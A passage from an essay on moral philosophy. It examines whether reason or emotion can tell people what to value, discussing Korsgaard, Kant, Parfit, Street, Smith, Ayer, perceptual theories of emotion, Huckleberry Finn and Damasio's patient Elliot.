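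Williams also accepts the uncomfortable consequence that a patient has no reason to take her medicine if she really has no wish to get well, even after deliberating without false beliefs. When a patient says she has no such wish, we usually suspect that at some level she does want to get well, and this may be what we mean when we tell her she has a reason to take the medicine.

### Korsgaard's two kinds of scepticism

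The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard replied to Hume and Williams in "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986). Russell sets out and criticises her argument in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*. Korsgaard distinguishes content scepticism, which is doubt about whether reason can tell people what to do, from motivational scepticism, which is doubt about whether it can move them to do it. Humeans often use motivational scepticism as a separate objection to Kant. Even if reason required the surgeon to admit his mistake, they say, it could not move him to do so. Korsgaard argues that this objection has no force unless content scepticism is already justified.

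Korsgaard agrees with Williams that a reason must be capable of moving people. But it only has to move them in so far as they are rational, and nobody is rational all the time. Rage, grief or illness can prevent someone from taking even an obvious means to something she wants. Korsgaard calls this "true irrationality" and thinks Hume overlooked it. So the surgeon may have a reason to tell the truth even if his duty leaves him unmoved, since he may be irrational. To rule this out, a Humean would have to show that reason does not require honesty, which is content scepticism.

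Korsgaard also points out that Williams has not shown what people's motivations contain. Perhaps every rational being has a capacity to be moved by pure practical reason. If so, the surgeon's duty would give him an internal reason, and Williams's rule would be compatible with Kant's ethics. This point seems right, though limited.

Russell objects that Korsgaard explains only why reasons sometimes fail to move people. When a reason does not move someone, she can mention grief or rage, but when it does, she says only that the person is rational. Similarly, damp may explain why a flame failed to set something alight, but we can still ask how flames set anything alight. Korsgaard anticipates this objection and replies that nobody asks for a special mechanism to explain why sound arguments convince people. Russell thinks this comparison is weakest in explaining action, where Korsgaard most needs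 it, because believing a conclusion does not make anyone's body move.

Korsgaard has not explained how pure reason moves anyone to act. Humeans can at least point to desires, which both sides agree exist, but their explanation of how desires move people to act is not much deeper. So the missing explanation alone is not enough reason to reject Kant.

### Taking the means to an end

Korsgaard later argued that even Humeans rely on a norm that desire cannot supply. In her example, Howard will die young without a course of injections, but he refuses them because he is terrified of needles. Most people would say that Howard wants to live and is irrationally refusing the means. But if his end is whatever he wants most at the time, then his end is to avoid needles, and refusing the injections achieves it. On this view nobody could fail to pursue their ends, so the rule that people should take the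 means to their ends could not guide anyone, because nobody could break it.

Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, argues that willing an end, rather than wanting it, gives someone a reason to take the means. To will an end is to set oneself to bring it about. If Howard has set himself to reach old age, he is committed to the injections however he feels at the time. A desire to be effective could not replace the rule that one should take the means to one's ends, because he would still need that rule to have a reason to do what satisfies the desire.

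Kant thought that only moral requirements raised a special problem about motivation, because a desire for the end could explain why people take the means. Korsgaard thinks this was a mistake. A person with a duty to stay healthy has a reason to exercise even if she does not want to be healthy.

Korsgaard goes further in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008), arguing that people are required to take the means to their ends only if there are also some ends they are required to have. If Howard could drop any end as soon as the means frightened him, he could always escape this requirement.

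But ordinary plans don't seem to depend on ends we are required to have. Nothing requires the patient to spend a week in Lisbon, but if she plans to and cannot get there without a ticket, she must either buy one or give up the plan. Korsgaard may be right that this rule does not come from desire, but the rule does not lead to morality by itself. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, also believes in a capacity for choice beyond belief and desire, but considers Korsgaard's attempt to derive so much from it extremely ambitious.

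*Against All Reason?* defends desire-based views by denying that there is any such norm. It proposes that a norm must be something we can reasonably expect people to follow and something they are able to break, and argues that no version of this one meets both conditions. For example, if Howard's ends include everything he has some wish for, he can easily neglect one, but we cannot reasonably expect him to pursue them all. If they include only what he is bent on doing, he cannot neglect them. Korsgaard needs willing to be something in between, a commitment that Howard can make and then fail to carry out. Most people think of a decision this way, so her account has some appeal.

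A Humean who rejects the norm cannot call Howard irrational for refusing the needle, but she can still say that his desire to see his grandchildren gives him a strong reason to get rid of his fear.

### The lying promise

Even if Korsgaard is right about means, Kant still has to show that reason can limit people's ends. He thinks it does so through the categorical imperative.

Korsgaard reconstructs how Kant arrives at the categorical imperative. If people had to make sincere promises only because God commands it, the duty would bind only those who must obey God. A law that binds every rational being cannot depend on a further law in this way. Once Kant sets all such conditions aside, only the law's universal form is left, so reason requires people to act on principles that could hold for everyone.

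In the *Groundwork*, Kant tests this on a man who needs money and knows he will never be able to repay it. Nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay, so he considers making a false promise. Kant asks him to imagine that everyone in need did the same. Nobody would believe such promises. The man therefore cannot will that everyone act on his principle while also using it to get a loan, because his lie works only if other people's promises are honest. This reasoning rules out the false promise but does not show that he is wrong to want the money.

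Hegel objected that the test is empty. It may show that universal lying would end promising, but it does not show what would be wrong with a world without promises. Korsgaard answers by including the man's purpose in his principle. He wants to make a false promise in order to get a loan, and universal lying would defeat that purpose, whether or not promising is a good thing. She admits that a rule against insincere promises is nearly a tautology, and that the real moral question is why people should not use such conventions to manipulate others.

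Her answer deals with Hegel's objection in this case, but the test also seems to rule out innocent plans. The patient shops early on Mondays because the supermarket is empty then. If everyone did the same, it would be full. A Kantian can say that the patient's real principle is to shop when it is quiet, which everyone could follow by shopping at different times. But the liar will want to redescribe his principle too, and we cannot tell from the test alone which descriptions to allow.

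Kant's example of a prosperous man who never helps anyone raises the other common objection, that the test relies on what people already want. Kant concedes that a world without help could exist, but says the man cannot will it because he may one day need help himself. This looks like an appeal to self-interest, but Kantians reply that anyone with ends and limited powers may need help, whatever those ends are. That is a good reply to most people, but a very tough man might prefer to risk going without help.

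### The fact of reason

Even if the test gives the right answers, people can ask why they should obey it. In the *Groundwork*, Kant tried to derive the moral law's authority from freedom. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* he gave up this attempt and called our awareness of the law a "fact of reason", which needs no proof and cannot have one. He imagined a ruler who threatens to hang a man unless he gives false evidence against an honest person. The man may not know whether he would refuse, but he has to admit that he could, and Kant thinks the man knows this because he knows he ought to refuse.

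Hume could accept every detail of this story and say that the man's sense of duty comes from feeling. Korsgaard notes that many readers consider the fact of reason a retreat into dogma. She thinks Kant did better in the *Groundwork* when he said that people have to act as if they were free. She imagines a woman who knows that a device in her brain will determine all her thoughts today. The woman decides to work, realises that the device made her decide this, rebels by deciding to go shopping, and realises that the device caused that decision too. Knowing about the device cannot help her decide, so she has to ignore it and choose as though she were free.

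This argument is convincing about choice, but it does not show that she must choose morally. She could choose as though she were free and still adopt the principle of pleasing herself. Korsgaard acknowledges that Kant still needed to prove that the principles we ought to treat as laws for ourselves are ones we would accept for anyone in our circumstances.

### Pain on a future Tuesday

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the English philosopher Derek Parfit described a man whose preferences pose a problem for Hume. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures as most people do, but is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that the names of the days are only a convention. When Tuesday comes, he minds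 the pain as much as anyone would.

Most people think this man is irrational, but he has made neither of the mistakes Hume allows us to criticise. He has no false beliefs, and he chooses effective means to what he wants. A Humean could try to fault him for incoherence, since he treats similar pains differently. But he may just have a basic aversion to pain on the other six days.

The American philosopher Sharon Street defended the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays in a 2009 article. On her view, what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from their own values together with the facts. She thinks we find the man irrational partly because we have not fully imagined him. We know nobody like him, so we tend to picture an ordinary person who is confused or deceiving himself. If his values really are coherent, and nothing in them counts against pain on a future Tuesday,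 Street thinks he is very strange but has made no mistake.

Street's defence is harder to accept because he will mind the pain when it comes. On Monday he is calm about the next day's operation, though he knows he will beg the surgeon to stop. Street can say that his values on Monday conflict with his values on Tuesday, much as two people's values might, and that neither set is mistaken. That is consistent, but having to say it seems to me a serious weakness in Hume's theory.

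### The coherent Caligula

Street discusses an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula, borrowed from the American philosopher Allan Gibbard. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows all the relevant facts, his desires fit together perfectly, and he takes the best means to satisfy them. Street accepts that he has most reason to torture people.

A Kantian has to find an error in Caligula's reasoning. She might ask whether he could will that everyone tortured others for pleasure, since someone would then torture him. But Caligula may accept this if it increases total suffering. Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity, and therefore everyone else's. Street replies that valuing something does not commit a person to any particular values, so Caligula can value his own projects and care nothing for his victims.

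Whether immorality must involve irrationality matters less in practice than one might expect of a question that, according to Worsnip in *Immorality and Irrationality*, people often consider among the deepest in moral philosophy. Street can say that the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop Caligula, and his victims would be no safer if he were irrational. Williams could accept that Caligula is rational and still call him cruel. Bagnoli (2025), in *The Predicament of Temporality*, traces Williams's criticisms of Kant to a disagreement about the function of reason. Someone who thinks that function is to help people live by what they care about will not be surprised that reason cannot reform Caligula.

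But Street's view leaves something out. When we say that Caligula should not torture people, we seem to mean that his victims' pain gives him a reason to stop, not only that our own values oppose it.

### Whether rational people would want the same things

Smith tried to explain how this could be true without abandoning a Humean account of action. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he proposed that people have reasons to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. A fully rational person would know which means lead to which ends, and her desires would form a general, coherent and unified set. Smith claimed that all fully rational people would converge on the same basic desires, whatever they wanted to begin with. Caligula would then have a reason to stop, because his fully rational self would want him to stop.

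Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, calls his earlier defence of this claim "a failure". He had hoped that moral argument would gradually lead good reasoners to agree. He now imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who study each other's premises carefully and reject them. One becomes a utilitarian, who wants the best overall consequences, and the other a contractualist, who wants principles that people could justify to one another. Smith could say which of them has reasoned badly only if he already knew which basic desires are rational, and he had been relying on agreement among good reasoners to settle that.

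Smith now argues from what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of thing have their own standard of success. A good parasite, for example, is good at living off its host. Smith thinks a good agent is good at learning about the world and satisfying its desires, and that an ideal agent would reliably do what it had most reason to do in any circumstances. An agent who met only Hume's standards would be less reliable, because it might act on today's desires in ways that frustrate next year's, and other agents might get in its way. To solve this, Smith proposes that ideal agents would all want everyone to have the capacities to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and would not want to interfere with anyone's use of them. Almost all their other desires could differ.

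Smith can therefore explain what is wrong in both hard cases. Parfit's man is defective because his choice on Monday frustrates what he will want on Tuesday, and Caligula is defective because he interferes with nearly everyone.

Smith's argument works better against Parfit's man, who has to bear the results of his own choices, than against Caligula. Other people's restraint makes Caligula more secure, but his own restraint towards them may not, especially if he has a large and loyal guard. Smith replies that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, and that this is part of what makes them ideal. But Caligula could agree that such a world would suit agents in general and still ask why he should want to be an ideal agent. Smith concedes that he has not yet shown that his conception of an ideal agent is the best available.

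## Whether emotions can tell us what is valuable

Korsgaard and Smith look to reason for ends that everyone ought to have, but their critics doubt that it can supply them. Perhaps people learn what is worth wanting through their feelings. For example, someone who is sickened by seeing a beating seems to learn something about beatings.

The usual objection is that feelings are private and nobody can check them. Two people who disagree about the temperature can consult another thermometer, but it is not clear what they could consult if one found a joke funny and the other found it disgusting.

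### Ayer's exclamation marks

In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer argued that a statement is literally meaningful only if it is true by definition or experience could count for or against it. He thought moral statements fail this test. For example, he held that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states nothing more than "You stole that money", and that "wrongly" works like a tone of horror or exclamation marks. On this view, which philosophers call emotivism, "Stealing money is wrong" expresses a feeling and is neither true nor false.

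Ayer thought that people who call stealing wrong are expressing disapproval, as a yawn expresses boredom, rather than reporting it. A report could be false, and a man can admit that he sometimes approves of what is bad without contradicting himself. Ayer also rejected claims to know moral truths by intuition, because what seems certain to one person seems false to another and they have no test to decide between them. He would have said the same about claims to know them by feeling.

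The philosopher G. E. Moore had pointed out that people argue about values, which would be strange if they were only expressing feelings. Ayer replied that these arguments are about facts. If the surgeon's colleagues disagree about whether he wronged his patient by hiding a mistake, they will argue about what he knew and whether it harmed her. Once they agree on the facts, Ayer thought, they can only appeal to principles they already share or insult each other.

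But people also argue by comparing cases. One colleague might say to another, "You were furious when the garage hid a fault in your car." The remark adds no fact about the surgeon, and the second colleague may have had no principle about hiding faults until she compared the two cases.

Emotivism also faces a logical problem, which the British philosopher Peter Geach raised in the 1960s. Someone can say "If it was wrong to hide the mistake, it was wrong to ask the nurse to hide it" without disapproving of anything. If he adds that it was wrong to hide the mistake, it follows that it was wrong to ask the nurse to hide it. This is hard to explain if "wrong" only expresses disapproval. Emotivism's defenders have proposed several explanations, but none is generally accepted.

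According to *Ayer's Ethical Theory* (2010), Hume clearly influenced Ayer's chapter on ethics, although the chapter is inconsistent with Hume's views. One difference is that Hume believed people could correct their moral feelings, even though he thought that taste colours the world with our own feelings. Ayer thought there was nothing for a moral feeling to be wrong about.

### What makes an emotion fitting

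Fear is the easiest emotion to check for correctness. It is fitting if its object is dangerous, and people can find out whether something is dangerous, such as whether a dog bites. Fear therefore has a standard of correctness that does not depend on how it feels.

An emotion can meet this standard by luck. Naar's *The Fittingness of Emotions* quotes an example from the philosophers Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni, in which Bernard is elated because an unreliable informant has told him that his wife is in good health. She is, so his elation is fitting, but it is not justified. The swimmer who flees the replica shark feels fear that is justified but not fitting.

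Fitting emotions also have to be in proportion. Mason says in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit* that if Josephine is only slightly ashamed of something very shameful, her shame is not fitting. Many philosophers think an emotion is fitting whenever it represents its object accurately, but Mason thinks proportion requires more. He describes Tony, whose fear accurately represents something as mildly dangerous, but who can think of nothing else and is desperate to get away. Mason concludes that the motivation has to be fitting too. Justin D'Arms has suggested that defenders of the accuracy view could reply that the whole emotion, including the attention and the urge to escape, represents the danger. If so, Tony's fear is inaccurate after all, which seems a more natural description of him.

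Naar doubts that fittingness is a matter of accuracy. When we say that someone is worthy of admiration, we mean that what she has done is a reason to admire her. He compares this with belief, where the truth of a claim is not by itself a reason to believe it, although evidence for it is.

If Naar is right, calling an emotion fitting is another value judgement, which Ayer could easily treat as another expression of feeling. This reply is weak for fear, because how often a dog bites is a plain fact, even if how much a bite matters is not. It is stronger for shame or indignation, because nobody can measure how shameful something is, and defining the shameful as whatever it is fitting to be ashamed of is circular.

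Christine Tappolet tries to break the circle. According to Kurth, Crosby and Basse's *Are emotions perceptions of value (and why this matters)?* (2018), she holds that people could not have the concept of the shameful if they had never felt shame, but that whether something is shameful does not depend on what anyone feels. To find out what is shameful, people discount feelings they have in conditions that tend to mislead them, such as shame felt while taking a drug known to cloud judgement. This gives people a way to check moral emotions, but a limited one, because a whole society can share a distorted feeling and have no practice of discounting it.

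### Cruel jokes and envy

D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson pointed out in 2000 that people often call an emotion inappropriate when they mean that it is wrong to feel it. A cruel joke about a colleague's stammer may be funny even though it would be unkind to laugh. Envy may be petty, but it can still be fitting if a rival has something good that the envious person lacks. D'Arms and Jacobson used the term "moralistic fallacy" for inferring that an emotion is unfitting because it would be morally wrong to feel it. Yao calls their warning "now-canonical".

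The distinction also applies to emotions that would be useful. Mason borrows the example of a demon who threatens to torture people unless they admire something that is not admirable. They would be better off admiring it, but that would not make it admirable. He also mentions a recently widowed parent who perhaps ought not to feel all the grief that the death merits, because the children would suffer. Similarly, the patient's family may urge her to stay calm because fear will slow her recovery. They may be right about the effect of fear, but that is not evidence that the operation is safe.

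Not every moral criticism of an emotion commits the fallacy. Someone who doesn't laugh at the joke about the stammer may find that its cruelty makes it less funny, which is a judgment about the joke rather than about the morality of laughing. Other emotions, such as guilt, are about moral matters. Guilt is fitting only if the person has done something wrong, so assessing whether it is fitting requires moral argument.

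### Seeing that something is dangerous

A fitting emotion is correct, but people don't necessarily learn anything from it, since a guess can also be correct. Tappolet and Sabine Döring make the stronger claim that emotions can show people what is valuable, much as sight shows them what is red.

In *The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion*, Milona quotes Döring's example of indignation at the harsh punishment of a toddler. When you feel this indignation, "it seems to you that the punishment is in fact unjust", just as it seems to you that a cat is on a mat when you see it there.

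Tappolet bases her case on a list of similarities between emotion and perception. There is something it is like to be afraid, as there is to see blue. People cannot decide to fear a dog, any more than they can decide to see the sky as blue. Things in the world cause both emotions and perceptions, and both can be mistaken. Neither requires the relevant concept, so a baby can be afraid without having the concept of danger.

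Tappolet accepts that emotions also differ from perceptions. A person has to see, hear, remember or imagine a dog before fearing it, but can see it without any earlier experience of it. Unlike seeing a clock, fear is unpleasant, makes the heart race and usually makes people want to get away. Tappolet answers that sight is not the only model of perception, and that any "form of openness to the world" should count. This answer is a little too convenient, because stretching the word "judgement" to cover every emotion made the judgement theory trivial, and stretching "perception" could do the same to hers.

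A more important question is whether emotions can justify beliefs about value the way sight justifies beliefs about colour. Someone who sees a cat on the mat is entitled to believe it is there without inferring this from anything else, unless she has reason to doubt her eyes. In *Epistemic perceptualism and neo-sentimentalist objections*, Cowan (2015) gives a limited defence of the view that emotions can justify beliefs about value in the same way. This justification is immediate, because it does not come from another belief, and defeasible, because further information can remove it.

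Suppose the patient leaves the surgeon's office afraid of him and cannot say why. On this view, her fear gives her some justification for believing that he is dangerous. If she then remembers that she has had five cups of coffee, which always make her jumpy, she loses that justification.

People can check what they see with a ruler or against what someone else sees, and sight has a long record of success. Fear has a much more mixed record, and experiments have found that it can distort people's estimates of risk. So even if fear justifies beliefs in the same way as sight, it probably gives them weaker support.

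Tappolet's account also bears on motivation. If fear represents danger and necessarily includes a desire to escape, it looks like one of Altham's besires, which are beliefs and desires at once. Tappolet avoids this by denying that fear must include a desire. Her evidence is Charles, a character invented by the philosopher Kendall Walton, who is terrified by a green slime in a horror film but does not try to leave the cinema. This is weak evidence, since Walton himself thought Charles was not really afraid. The German philosopher Max Scheler, writing in the 1910s, took the opposite view. *Phenomenology and the Perceptual Model of Emotion* (Poellner, 2016) explains that, for Scheler, to feel something as valuable is already to feel its attraction, so this kind of knowledge moves people without the thought "I ought". If Scheler was right, Hume separated learning about the world too sharply from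 being moved by it.

### Being afraid for a reason

The philosopher Michael Brady and others argue that emotions differ from perceptions because people have emotions for reasons. A patient who is afraid of her surgeon might give as her reason that he hardly looked at her scan. Someone who sees a cat can tell us only what caused her to see it, such as that the cat came in through the window.

This difference casts doubt on the claim that fear justifies belief. If the patient fears the surgeon because he hardly looked at her scan, then that is also her reason for thinking him dangerous, and her fear seems to add nothing. It would be odd for her to count the fact that his carelessness frightened her as a second piece of evidence.

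Milona suggests replying that "strictly speaking, one is always angry for no reason". On this view, people talk as if they had reasons for anger because anger depends heavily on beliefs and choices, which they do have reasons for. He admits that this may count against the theory, though not severely, but the problem seems more serious than that. If a man is angry with his wife because he thinks she forgot to tell him about a party, and he then learns that she left him three messages, we expect him to stop being angry as well as to change his belief, and we would call him unreasonable if he stayed angry.

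Tappolet's supporters could say instead that people often cannot identify what they are responding to. The patient may have noticed the surgeon glance at the clock and call her by the wrong name, without being able to recall either. Her fear would then be her only evidence. This reply is better, though it applies only to some emotions.

### The nervous flyer

A woman who is afraid of flying boards a plane to visit her sister. She knows that far fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash, but she grips the armrest when the engines change pitch.

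On the perceptual account, the plane looks dangerous to her although she believes it is safe. The usual comparison is with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of the same length have arrowheads pointing in different directions, and one looks longer even to someone who has measured them.

The American philosopher Bennett Helm objects that the comparison makes her seem too rational. Nobody is irrational for seeing the lines as unequal after measuring them, but fearing a plane that one judges to be safe does seem irrational in some way. The account that treats fear as a judgement makes her too irrational, by giving her contradictory beliefs, and the perceptual account seems to make her not irrational at all.

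According to Kurth and colleagues, Tappolet replies that emotions are easier to change than the senses, and that only states we have some hope of changing can be irrational. The flyer can take a course and get over her fear, but nobody can train himself out of the Müller-Lyer illusion. This reply is incomplete, because a state can be changeable without being irrational. A short-sighted man could easily correct his blurred vision with glasses, but the blurred vision is not irrational, and at most he is foolish not to buy the glasses.

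Döring answers that fear and judgement can conflict without contradicting each other, because the flyer can fear the plane without accepting that it is dangerous. Poellner finds her defence persuasive. It explains why the flyer is less confused than someone who believes both that the plane is safe and that it isn't, but it largely leaves unexplained why she still seems irrational. She may seem so because she is wrong to keep thinking about a question she has already settled. Brady has proposed an explanation of this kind, which fits his account of what emotions are for.

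### Whether the value comes first

Jean Moritz Müller and Olivier Massin think we notice something's value before we respond to it emotionally, whereas the perceptual account says we notice it through the emotion. In *How (Not) to Think of Emotions as Evaluative Attitudes*, Müller (2017) considers the claim that Sam is angry about Sally's remark, but not because it seems even remotely offensive to him. This makes no sense, so its seeming offensive must be Sam's reason for being angry. But nobody can respond to a feature of a remark before being aware of it, so Sam cannot have discovered the remark's offensiveness by getting angry. Müller concludes that in getting angry, a person acknowledges an offence he has already noticed.

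Deonna and Teroni take a position between Müller's and Tappolet's. They agree with Tappolet that emotions make people aware of value, but deny that danger is part of what fear represents. They compare fear with belief. Someone who believes that it is raining takes this to be true, but her belief is about the rain, not about truth. In the same way, someone who fears a dog takes it as dangerous, but her fear is only about the dog. In their view, she experiences the dog as dangerous by feeling her body get ready to run, freeze or strike first.

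Massin (2021), in *The reactive theory of emotions*, compares the theories by applying each to the fear of a tiger.

| Account | What it is to fear the tiger | The person's reason for fearing it, according to Massin |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual (Tappolet, Döring) | To experience it as dangerous | Its sharp teeth |
| Attitudinal (Deonna and Teroni) | To have an attitude that is correct only if it is dangerous | Its sharp teeth |
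| Reactive (Massin) | To have that attitude in reaction to its apparent danger | Its danger |

Massin thinks that people fear tigers because tigers are dangerous, and that sharp teeth matter only because they make tigers dangerous.

The reactive theory is plausible in many everyday cases. The patient, for example, became frightened after hearing the death rate and understanding that the operation was dangerous. But the theory's defenders have to explain how people perceive value before they feel anything. They can say that the patient inferred the danger from the death rate, but it is harder to explain how someone could perceive that a piece of music is moving without being moved. According to Poellner, Scheler thought nobody could, because experiencing something as valuable has to include a felt attraction or repulsion. Tappolet's supporters can add that the remark's seeming offensive to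 Sam may be part of his anger rather than something that comes before it. This answers Müller's example, but they then need another explanation of why we say that Sam is angry *because* the remark seems offensive.

Deonna and Teroni's main argument against the perceptual account is that fear, anger and joy seem to be different ways of relating to things, as believing and hoping are. Tappolet instead treats them as one kind of perception with different contents. Milona replies that sight and hearing are also different kinds of experience, and that we can plausibly tell them apart by what they present, such as colours and sounds. The same could be true of anger and fear.

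Deonna and Teroni argue in a later article, *Which Attitudes for the Fitting Attitude Analysis of Value?*, that their theory has the best prospects of explaining how people could build their concepts of value from an understanding of their own emotions. A child who understands fear as the experience of danger must already have the concept of danger, so she cannot derive it from her understanding of fear. She can if she understands fear as her body's readiness to escape. They note that this shows only that the perceptual theory cannot be combined with the view that value concepts come from concepts of fitting emotions, not that the perceptual theory is false.

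The choice between these theories may make little difference to the patient. Deonna and Teroni agree with Tappolet that fear can make people aware of danger. If Müller and Massin are right, her fear is only a sign that something has struck her as dangerous. When she cannot say what frightened her, that sign may be as useful to her as a perception of danger.

### Fear as a reason to look again

Brady argues instead, in *Emotional Insight* (2013), that emotions help people learn about value mainly by directing their attention. Suppose a woman hears a noise downstairs at night and is frightened. Her fear keeps her listening and looking for reasons to think she is or isn't in danger, but it does not justify her in believing there is a burglar. If she hears a drawer open, she has a reason to believe someone is in the house and no longer needs to rely on her fear. If she hears the cat, she goes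 back to sleep. Until she finds out, she may reasonably treat her fear as a stand-in for reasons she does not yet have.

This explains why it sounds odd to cite both a fear and its causes as evidence. Once the patient remembers that the surgeon hardly looked at her scan, his carelessness replaces her fear as her reason to distrust him. It also explains what is wrong with the nervous flyer's fear, which keeps her listening to the engines long after she has good reason to stop and wastes attention she could give to her book.

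But fear biases attention. The frightened woman listens for footsteps and not for the cat, and every creak begins to sound like a footstep. A jealous husband examines his wife's phone bill closely and thinks he has found several reasons for his jealousy. Brady's account works best when a person looks for evidence against the emotion as well as for it, and emotions do not reliably lead people to do this.

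People also can't always find a reason that could take the emotion's place. Someone who looks into a possible burglary can find evidence such as a broken window, but someone who is horrified by a flogging and asks what is wrong with it will soon reach the fact that it hurts. If she then asks why pain matters, she may have nothing to go on except what it is like to feel it or to see someone else feel it. Brady's account may therefore apply better to danger than to the badness of pain.

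### Huckleberry Finn

In chapter 16 of Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck, a white boy from the slave state of Missouri, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with his friend Jim, who has run away from his owner, Miss Watson. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to torment him. He asks himself what Miss Watson ever did to him that he should help rob her. He decides to turn Jim in and paddles off in a canoe, feeling better at once. Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. Two men hunting for runaways then ask Huck whether the man on the raft is black or white. He tries to tell them the truth but cannot, says Jim is white, and goes back to the raft sure he has done wrong.

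Bennett's (1974) *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* made the episode famous among philosophers. Bennett observes that all the reasons are on the side of Huck's conscience, since Huck can cite Miss Watson's property and the harm he is doing her, but against these he only feels sick. Bennett sees a conflict between a bad morality and sympathy, in which Huck acts on his sympathy. He treats sympathy as a feeling rather than a moral judgement.

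Bennett thinks people should sometimes act against their sympathy. A mother should hand her sick child over to the doctor even when he screams and clings to her. Principles also help people to behave decently when they are tired or angry and feel little for anyone. He recommends checking principles against sympathies without giving sympathy "a blank cheque". His example is Wilfred Owen, who went into the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier. After watching a man die in a gas attack, Owen could no longer accept that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country.

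Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves more credit than this suggests, because people deserve praise when they respond to what actually makes an action right, whether or not they think of it that way. Huck cannot betray Jim because he responds to him as a person. According to Holton's *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Arpaly holds that Huck does not believe "anywhere in his head" that he is acting rightly. James Montmarquet objected that Huck cannot deserve praise for acting on a moral belief he does not have. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects this objection. Zoë Johnson King argued that if Huck has no idea that he is doing right, he does right only by accident.

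Holton answers Johnson King with an example about bicycles. To turn left, a cyclist first turns the handlebars briefly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean. Most cyclists don't know they do this, but they do it reliably and not by accident.

Even so, Holton doubts that Huck is as unaware as Arpaly thinks. When Twain read the episode aloud on a lecture tour about ten years after writing the book, he added a line in which Huck "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". Holton argues that sympathy pushes people towards moral beliefs as directly as sight pushes them towards beliefs about what is in front of them. If so, Huck's sympathy for Jim would have made him begin to doubt what he had learned in Missouri, which is more believable for a boy in his position. But in the published novel Huck says that he "knowed very well" he had done wrong, and Holton has to take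 him to mean wrong by the standards of his conscience.

Readers admire Huck's sympathy partly because they already know that slavery is wrong. The story shows that a feeling can be right when a considered judgement is wrong, but not that Huck had any way of knowing his feeling was right.

### How to tell from the inside

The flyer and Huck each have a strong feeling that conflicts with what they sincerely believe and does not go away when they think about it. Huck is right to act on his feeling, but the flyer would be right to ignore hers.

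Neither the flyer nor Huck can tell the difference by how strong the feelings are, since the flyer may be more frightened than Huck is sorry for Jim. Huck also cannot settle the matter by siding with emotion against reason, because he has emotions on both sides. His conscience makes him feel guilty for helping Jim, but he notices that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, so he concludes there is no point in trying to do right.

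Huck might have done better to ask where his judgement came from, since a belief that people hold only because nobody has been allowed to question it is a poor reason to override a feeling. The flyer's belief that planes are safe rests on records of millions of flights, in which crashes would have been noticed. Huck, however, believes Jim is property because adults told him so, in a town where many of them owned slaves. Holton quotes Twain's recollection that in his schooldays nobody around him ever criticised slavery, and that local preachers taught that God approved of it.

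Huck could also have asked what his feeling responds to. The flyer's fear rises when the engines change pitch, which has almost nothing to do with whether the plane will crash. Huck's sympathy should grow when Jim talks about buying his wife and children out of slavery, and it weakens his resolve to turn Jim in when Jim thanks him for keeping a promise. Both bear on how one should treat Jim. But Huck would have to see this, and he has been taught that a slave's plans for his own children are a kind of theft. He is horrified when Jim says he will steal the children if he cannot buy them.

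Getting to know the object of a feeling sometimes helps show whether to trust the feeling. A bigot's disgust at his new neighbours may fade after he has eaten with them a few times, while Huck's sympathy for Jim grows stronger the longer they share a raft. This is some evidence in favour of the sympathy, but not proof, because people also grow fond of swindlers and can get used to cruelty. Bennett used Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, as an example of someone who felt sympathy for his victims and overrode it, but Holton finds no evidence that Himmler felt any. Himmler told his officers that it would be a crime to worry about these "human animals". If he felt no sympathy, he had no conflict to make him wonder whether his principles were wrong.

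Every test of this kind depends on a further judgement about what matters, and that judgement may be as corrupt as the one being tested. The flyer can at least check how often planes crash. Huck could have asked Jim what it was like to be owned, and the patient frightened by her surgeon's hurry can ask him to go through the scan with her again.

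## What happens to decisions when emotion is damaged

Huck and the nervous flyer each have to decide how far to trust a strong feeling. Someone who felt very little would not have this problem, and a Stoic might expect such a person to decide better. Neurologists have studied people who feel almost this little after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain.

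### Elliot

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, a man in his thirties who had been a good husband and father with a responsible job in business. A tumour the size of a small orange was pressing on his frontal lobes. Surgeons removed it, along with the tissue it had damaged, and he recovered physically.

Back at work, Elliot could not keep to a task. If he had to sort a client's documents, he might spend the whole day reading one of them, or all afternoon deciding whether to sort them by date, size or relevance. His employer dismissed him. He ignored his friends' warnings, put all his savings into a scheme with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. His marriage ended, as did a brief second one.

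Elliot's intelligence was still in the superior range, and his memory, language and attention were normal. He did well on a card-sorting test that most patients with frontal damage fail. Damasio's colleagues gave him everyday problems, such as how to keep a spouse from getting angry about a broken flower pot, or what might happen after a bank teller hands over too much money. He thought of as many solutions as other people did and considered consequences more often. He scored well on a test of moral reasoning, although other patients with this damage judge some moral questions unusually. At the end of one session, after listing plenty of sensible options, he added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

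At first Damasio paid little attention to Elliot's emotions. Then he noticed that Elliot told the story of his own ruin calmly, without seeming to hold anything back, and that Damasio found it more painful than Elliot did. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, Elliot said that subjects that had once moved him strongly no longer did. Damasio suspected that without feeling, Elliot could not give different values to different options. It is hard to stop comparing sorting by date with sorting by size if neither seems better.

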